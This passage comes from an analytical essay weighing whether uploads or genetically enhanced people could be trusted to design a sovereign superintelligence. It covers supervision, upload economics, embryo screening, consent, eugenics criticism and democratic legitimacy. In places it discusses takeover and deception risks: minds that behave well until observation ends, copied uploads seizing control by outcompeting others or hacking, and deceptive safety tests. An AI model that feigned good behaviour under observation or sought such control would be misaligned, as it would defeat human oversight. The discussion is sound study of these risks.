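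Chalmers suggests a safeguard for machines that would also suit people. Each generation of machines would strongly oppose creating the next until others had studied the current one and agreed to continue. Enhanced researchers could similarly promise not to enhance themselves further without outside approval. This would slow them down, but it would keep the gap between them and their supervisors small enough for supervision to be effective.

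The programme could also include uploads, people treated with gene editing and people grown from selected embryos, so that a fault in one method wouldn't affect the other groups. If all the groups had to agree before anyone built a sovereign, one faulty method would be less likely to decide the outcome. Finally, the programme could keep enhanced people away from real power while they were under observation, but a patient and very intelligent person with bad intentions could behave well until the observation ended.

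### An upload or a trained AI

Chalmers thinks there is much to be said for emulation and enhancement, because the resulting minds would share our basic values. Those values have faults, but people understand the faults well. This argument, that humans are "pre-aligned", is a reason to choose an upload over an AI of similar ability to help design a sovereign, but only if the upload is an accurate copy.

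Supporters also argue that developers would be less tempted to cut corners with an upload than with an AI. An AI can work well with slightly wrong goals, and the company releasing it may not notice. An upload would have to be quite close to a human brain to work at all, so its motives would probably be close to human ones. A group of a thousand uploads could also restrain the few who turned out to be dangerous, as societies do with people.

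The memo disagrees. AI developers will have put far more effort into designing and testing their systems than anyone will have put into uploads, and they can see more of what happens inside those systems. Training on human writing also gives an AI a great deal of information about what people value. People aren't obviously trustworthy, and even a perfect copy of a good person would be living in circumstances no human has ever faced. The memo argues that an upload might behave as if drunk or insane.

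Knowing what people value helps less than it seems to, because a con artist knows it too. The claim about seeing inside AI systems is stronger. But an upload would also be a program, so researchers could record everything that happened in it and compare it with a century of research in psychology and medicine. No comparable body of research exists for AI systems, and each new model may differ from the last. On the other hand, developers can test an AI millions of times and discard it if it fails, while doing this to an upload might mean creating and killing people.

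Uploads and AIs might also fail in different ways. An AI with the wrong goals would probably be indifferent to people. An upload with damaged sympathy might still have human spite, and some writers fear this could lead to something worse than extinction. But an upload with only slightly altered values might still produce a future most people would find acceptable, whereas many alignment researchers expect small errors in an AI's goals to be fatal.

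An accurate upload of a decent person, running at close to normal speed among friends, would probably be safer than an equally able AI whose goals nobody could verify. This advantage would shrink each time engineers made the upload faster, isolated it or altered it to make it smarter, because the evidence about ordinary people would apply to it less. Most of the advantage would disappear if researchers found a reliable way to check an AI's goals.

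## Who would be enhanced first

Even a perfect enhancement method would preserve only the values of its recipients, so someone would have to choose who receives it. The choice matters far more for uploads than for children.

### Copies and children

Suppose clinics produce a thousand strongly enhanced children in 2035 and another thousand in 2040. The older group would have a five-year head start, but each member would still be one person with one job. They would have grown up in a thousand families with different religions and politics, and governments would have had about twenty-five years to prepare for them.

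An upload's owner could make copies of that worker as fast as new chips arrived. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, imagines a country four years ahead of its nearest rival, as she says the United States was with the atomic bomb. If it ran its uploads at a thousand times normal speed, it would have four thousand years of thinking time before the rival caught up. Salamon hopes the leader would spend that time on safety. She also warns that copies of a single person could take over, by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking.

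The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests a much slower start. At five times normal speed, a four-year lead would give uploads only twenty years of working time. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 uploads, so the first uploads would be a small and very expensive staff. The danger from copying would grow as chips got cheaper, or as modellers found simpler programs that worked equally well.

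### Uploads in a free market

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if scientists could copy a brain before anyone could program an AI as able as a person. He assumed that copying would be cheap and that investors could lend uploads the money for it.

His example is an uploaded contract lawyer. A copy of her needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work at once. She might agree to another copy as long as its wages would pay for its computer and its loan and leave it a life worth living. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so wages fall to the least she would accept. By then many other contract lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of her. If the same happened in other trades, copies of the first few dozen uploads could do almost all the world's work.

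In this economy, lenders decide who goes first. Hanson expected them to choose able people with extreme and pliable values, because people willing to accept a hard life for low pay are more likely to repay a loan. Lenders would have no reason to look for good judgement about a sovereign superintelligence.

Hanson still opposed a ban. He thought total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares in the lending firms could get richer even as their wages fell, and governments could tax uploads to help the rest. In his later book *The Age of Em* (2016), some biological humans live on investment income at the margins of an upload society. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a review in Scientific American, called even this too optimistic, because uploads clever enough to run the economy would probably find a way to take that income as well.

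All of this would be delayed because the first uploads would cost far more per hour than the professionals they replaced, so no lender would pay for the lawyer's first copy. Existing AI also undermines Hanson's assumption that nothing else could do the work, although a legal moratorium on AI could make that assumption true again.

Under a moratorium, though, his warning about delay would apply. The longer people wait, the cheaper and faster computers become, and the bigger the first upload's advantage over later ones. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) also concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. This is a problem for a plan that needs many years of careful animal tests, unless the moratorium also holds back the development of computer chips.

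### Copies that would die for one another

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour superorganisms, his term for groups of copied uploads whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A superorganism could save a copy of a worker at her most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. An upload that wanted to go on living would resist this, so its employer would get less work from the same computer.

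Shulman thought some people might accept being deleted. A soldier willing to die for her country once might do it many times if another copy could continue her life afterwards. He also cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

Such copies could make war more likely. Suppose a country can destroy its enemy with a surprise attack, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own inhabitants. Ordinary people would see a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism might consider the war worthwhile because it could replace its losses from saved copies once it had captured the enemy's hardware.

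The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Two countries that distrusted each other could inspect each other's laboratories with joint teams of copies, then reset the inspectors so they remembered no secrets. Within one country, a government could staff its whole police force with copies of one person and replace each copy before its views could change. Shulman saw that this could protect a democracy or make a dictatorship permanent. He recommended choosing, testing and training the first uploads carefully, so that any group that came to dominate would have decent values.

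Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, presenting Shulman's paper as extra support for the idea that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world, which he had recently debated with Yudkowsky. Shulman's case is a theory about competition. Nobody knows how a real upload would feel when it was about to be deleted, and someone who accepts deletion in a philosophy survey might change their mind at that point.

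### One owner or many

The case for putting all uploads under one regulated body is that, without rivals, it could test each change slowly and refuse to sell copies to armies.

The case against limiting enhancement to a small group is that nobody else could stop that group. tsvibt argues that when only a few people have a powerful technology, people with bad aims may capture it, or the group's morals may drift away from everyone else's. If everyone has it, the majority can better restrain the few who misuse it. This argument applies well to genetic enhancement, because one family's enhanced child doesn't prevent another family from having one, but less well to uploads, because whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies.

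Eckersley and Sandberg think computer security determines whether publishing the methods of emulation would make it safer. Publishing should help if owners can protect their computers, but it might make things worse if thieves can easily take over other people's processors and run stolen copies there. They tentatively favour open research, but they were writing about emulation in general. The enhancement-first plan has an extra reason for secrecy, since AI developers might use the results.

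For uploads, the best compromise may be a single organization controlled by several governments, each of which could stop the machines running the uploads but could not start a new copy alone. For children, wide access to enhancement seems safer and fairer.

### Who can buy embryo screening

Embryo screening is the only part of the plan that is already on sale. In 2025 Orchid, a Californian company, charged about $2,500 per embryo, and Nucleus Genomics in New York advertised a package for $5,999. Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?* puts the price of Herasight's service, which includes predicted intelligence, at up to $50,000. Orchid calculates only health risks, according to an NPR report on WAER (2026). *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how customers of Genomic Prediction, which tests only for health, could send their raw data to Nucleus for predictions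 of IQ and handedness.

Parents need IVF first. Live Science (2026) puts one American cycle at tens of thousands of dollars, and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, doesn't cover it. IVF can cost much less in other countries. A reader commenting on *The practical guide to superbabies* found a Czech clinic that listed it at about €3,300, but didn't know what screening the clinic offered.

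Few figures exist on who buys these services. One seller told NPR that its clients are "risk averse" people who want healthy children. Eurofertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026), a web page that gives no source for the figure, reports that Herasight has screened "hundreds of embryos". If each couple had five, 500 embryos would mean 100 couples. Who these first customers are hardly matters for the plan, since the likely gain is a few IQ points, but it would matter much more if strong enhancement went on sale at similar prices.

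### What the law allows

Al Majalla reports that many jurisdictions, including Britain, forbid parents to screen embryos for traits such as height. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved. Germany and France also restrict embryo testing to serious medical reasons, while the United States has no federal law about which traits parents may select. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients were asking clinics for their embryos' genetic data and sending it to Herasight in America.

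Countries are much stricter about heritable editing, which changes DNA that children will pass on. Baylis and colleagues (2020) found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable editing. So parents can legally buy weak enhancement in some places, but many countries would have to change their laws before anyone there could legally try strong enhancement by editing.

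### What the public thinks

The Pew Research Center has asked several times about making people more intelligent. Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Science*, instead asked Americans whether they would use embryo screening if they were already having IVF and the screening was free. Furrer and colleagues (2024) asked Americans which uses of screening they approved of.

| Survey | People asked | Question, in brief | Answers |
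|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2018 | 2,537 American adults | Is changing a baby's genes to make it more intelligent appropriate, or does it take technology too far? | 19% appropriate, 80% too far |
| Pew, 2019–20 | Adults in 20 countries and territories | Is the same change appropriate, or a misuse of technology? | Median 14% appropriate, 82% misuse |
| Pew, 2021 | 10,260 American adults | Would widespread use of brain chips that improve thinking be good or bad for society? | 13% good, 56% bad |
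| Meyer and colleagues | 6,823 Americans | Would you screen embryos to improve your child's chance of attending a top-100 college? | 38% more likely than not |
| Furrer and colleagues | 1,435 American adults | Do you approve of screening embryos for behavioural traits? | 36% approve |

People seem much more willing to select an embryo than to edit one. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, 28% said they were more likely than not to edit an embryo's genes for the same purpose, compared with 68% for using a test-preparation course. Attitudes also differ by country, and in India 64% of Pew's respondents thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to make it more intelligent.

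None of these questions mentioned AI or covered whether enhanced people should make decisions about a superintelligence. People who dislike the idea of editing babies to give them an advantage might accept it as protection against extinction, or they might find it more sinister.

### The candidates

Arbital's example of uploading fifty researchers assumes that AI safety researchers would go first. They already know the problem, and many have worried about it for years. But the field is small, and many of its members know one another and have read the same things. One supporter of uploading has said he would really trust fewer than ten people with it. If the plan's advocates choose the candidates, they may well choose their friends or themselves.

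**Volunteers near death.** Hanson suggested that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people who arranged for a company to freeze them after death in the hope of revival. Researchers might more easily get legal permission to dissect their brains. Dying volunteers also have less to lose, so they needn't be reckless to agree. But companies have frozen only a few hundred people, freezing may have damaged their brains, and nobody picked them for their judgement. Scanning someone with dementia would also reproduce the dementia in the upload.

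States might choose the first people to be uploaded. Governments could afford uploads long before uploading was profitable, and a democratic government has some right to act for its citizens. But officials would be tempted to choose loyal people, and by Shulman's argument, loyal copies would be very useful to an army.

Wealthy parents get embryo screening first. Uploads would be controlled first by whoever owned the chips to run them, and the person who paid might not be the person scanned. Neither wealth nor a willingness to work for low pay is a good reason to trust someone with a sovereign superintelligence.

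Enhancement could realistically be open to **anyone who wants it** if the method is genetic and cheap, but the first uploads would be limited to a few thousand because the world wouldn't have enough chips for more. A lottery among qualified volunteers from many countries would at least prevent any one group from filling all the places, though someone would still have to decide who qualifies.

Choosing whom to trust is simpler with genetic enhancement, because parents could decide to have enhanced children for their own reasons, and decades later an institution could choose researchers from among them based on how they had lived. An upload programme could choose adults with long public records, but it would have to do so before anyone knew how uploading affects people.

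### Consent to being scanned

Every practical method of scanning a whole brain destroys it. In most countries, a doctor who killed a healthy volunteer to scan their brain would commit a crime, even with the volunteer's consent. Some countries allow assisted dying, and a few let patients donate organs afterwards, a possible model for brain donation. But unlike an organ donor, the patient may hope to wake up in a computer, so doctors would have to explain that the copy might be damaged and that philosophers disagree about whether it would be the same person.

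The copy would need protections too. *Can software suffer?* (2014) describes an article in which Anders Sandberg examined such problems, including the legal status of several copies running at once. A volunteer might agree to let researchers make fifty copies and delete forty-nine, but each of those forty-nine might object.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine what safety testing could mean for an upload. In their story, governments have halted advanced AI, and in 2080 a company builds an emulation called Emma by combining scans of thousands of volunteers, though Emma herself never volunteered. The company tricks her into believing she has escaped, to see what she will do, and erases her memory when it dislikes the result. It runs her through about ten million years of experience in under two years, and makes short-lived copies of her to solve small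 problems.

Bradley and Saad say that treating a human this way would be grossly wrong, and that developers should delay making such minds until they have solved the ethical problems. Yet Shulman recommends staged situations and exhaustive psychological tests because they could show whether an upload is trustworthy. A programme could reduce the conflict by telling volunteers about the tests, letting every copy refuse, and storing copies instead of deleting them. The tests would then reveal less, because people who know they might be in a test may behave better.

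### Children with a mission

No child consents to being born or to their genes, but the reason for having the child would be unusual here. Parents might want a baby for its own sake and also hope that it becomes a scientist. A programme that paid for a thousand children so that some of them would solve the alignment problem would be treating them partly as a means to that end.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults shouldn't close off choices the child will later want to make. Higher intelligence would probably open more careers than it closed. But pressure could close them again, for example if a child learned at ten that her country had paid for her genes and expected her to save the world. Some supporters of enhancement share this worry. One commenter on *The practical guide to superbabies* objected to the word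 "superbabies" because it makes children sound like products or tools.

A decent programme therefore could not attach conditions to the treatment, and would have to let the children become musicians or farmers. It would then need many more children. If one in twenty chose alignment research, producing fifty researchers would require enhancing a thousand children, and the other 950 would be free to do anything else, including building AI.

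### The eugenics charge

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in its name, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Its supporters often claimed to be raising intelligence, so any plan to produce cleverer people gets compared to eugenics.

Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of something more extreme, which it calls "digital eugenics". According to the article, they want to replace humanity with superior digital beings and object to present-day AI only because it would be the wrong replacement. The article quotes Yudkowsky saying he would sacrifice all of humanity to get superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed life, if that were the only reliable way, though he doesn't think people face that choice. It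 also quotes him wondering whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children if people could have "transhuman" ones instead.

The article is about the distant-future hopes of the people it criticizes and doesn't discuss embryo selection or the enhancement-first plan. Yudkowsky and Soares could support the plan for its safety benefits whatever they hoped for later. The quotations are still relevant to who decides, because someone who thinks an unenhanced child is at a serious disadvantage may give too little weight to the wishes of people who want to stay as they are.

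Defenders reply that eugenics was evil because of its coercion and its contempt for the people it targeted. They want enhancement to be voluntary and widely available, and tsvibt says that it would spread power only under those conditions. This answers the comparison with forced sterilisation but is less convincing about social pressure. If most parents in a city chose enhancement, the others might feel that they had to, even if no law required it. Futurists already talk of a "Gattaca Stack", a combination of embryo screening, editing, artificial wombs and lab-grown eggs and sperm, which WYSU (2026) traces to *Gattaca*, a 1997 film about a society that sorts people by their genes.

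Wide access also conflicts with the plan's need for careful selection. If anyone can have the treatment, nobody can ensure that enhanced people are kind or that they stay out of AI companies. But the programme looks more like what its critics fear if a committee picks only people it considers wise and good. Supporters can avoid much of this conflict by offering the treatment to everyone and strictly testing only those who would design a sovereign.

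### Deciding for everyone else

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that even a single uploaded person would be very powerful and cut off from humanity, though that person might also end the immediate danger from AI. People could reasonably be grateful to the upload for ending the danger and still refuse to let the upload choose their future. They could likewise refuse to let fifty enhanced researchers choose it, even if the researchers announced that they could build a safe sovereign.

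Societies often let small groups make important decisions, such as a central bank setting interest rates or a jury sending someone to prison. Legislatures can change the bank's powers, and courts can overturn the verdict. But nobody may be able to undo a decision to build a sovereign, so the researchers would need approval beforehand.

Ordinary people couldn't check the technical work or the risk estimates based on it, but they could judge whether a given risk was worth taking. The researchers might say that the sovereign has a 2% chance of killing everyone and would probably cure most diseases. Voters could then say whether they would accept that risk, and whether they would rather wait twenty years for it to fall to 1%. Several independent groups of enhanced people could publish separate estimates, so that the public didn't depend on one group's honesty.

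The vote would need new rules. Hanson noted that "one man, one vote" might have to change once people could copy themselves, since an upload with a thousand copies could otherwise cast a thousand votes. Countries would also disagree, as the Indian answers to Pew's question suggest, and a worldwide majority could approve a risk that most people in some countries had rejected. Requiring every government to agree would protect those countries, but it would also let any one government block a sovereign forever.

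According to the memo, uploads probably would not add much legitimacy to such decisions, because biological humans with AI tools could oversee them at far lower cost. Enhanced people could explain the choice better than anyone now alive, and perhaps find options nobody has thought of, but their right to act would have to come from the people who would live with the result.
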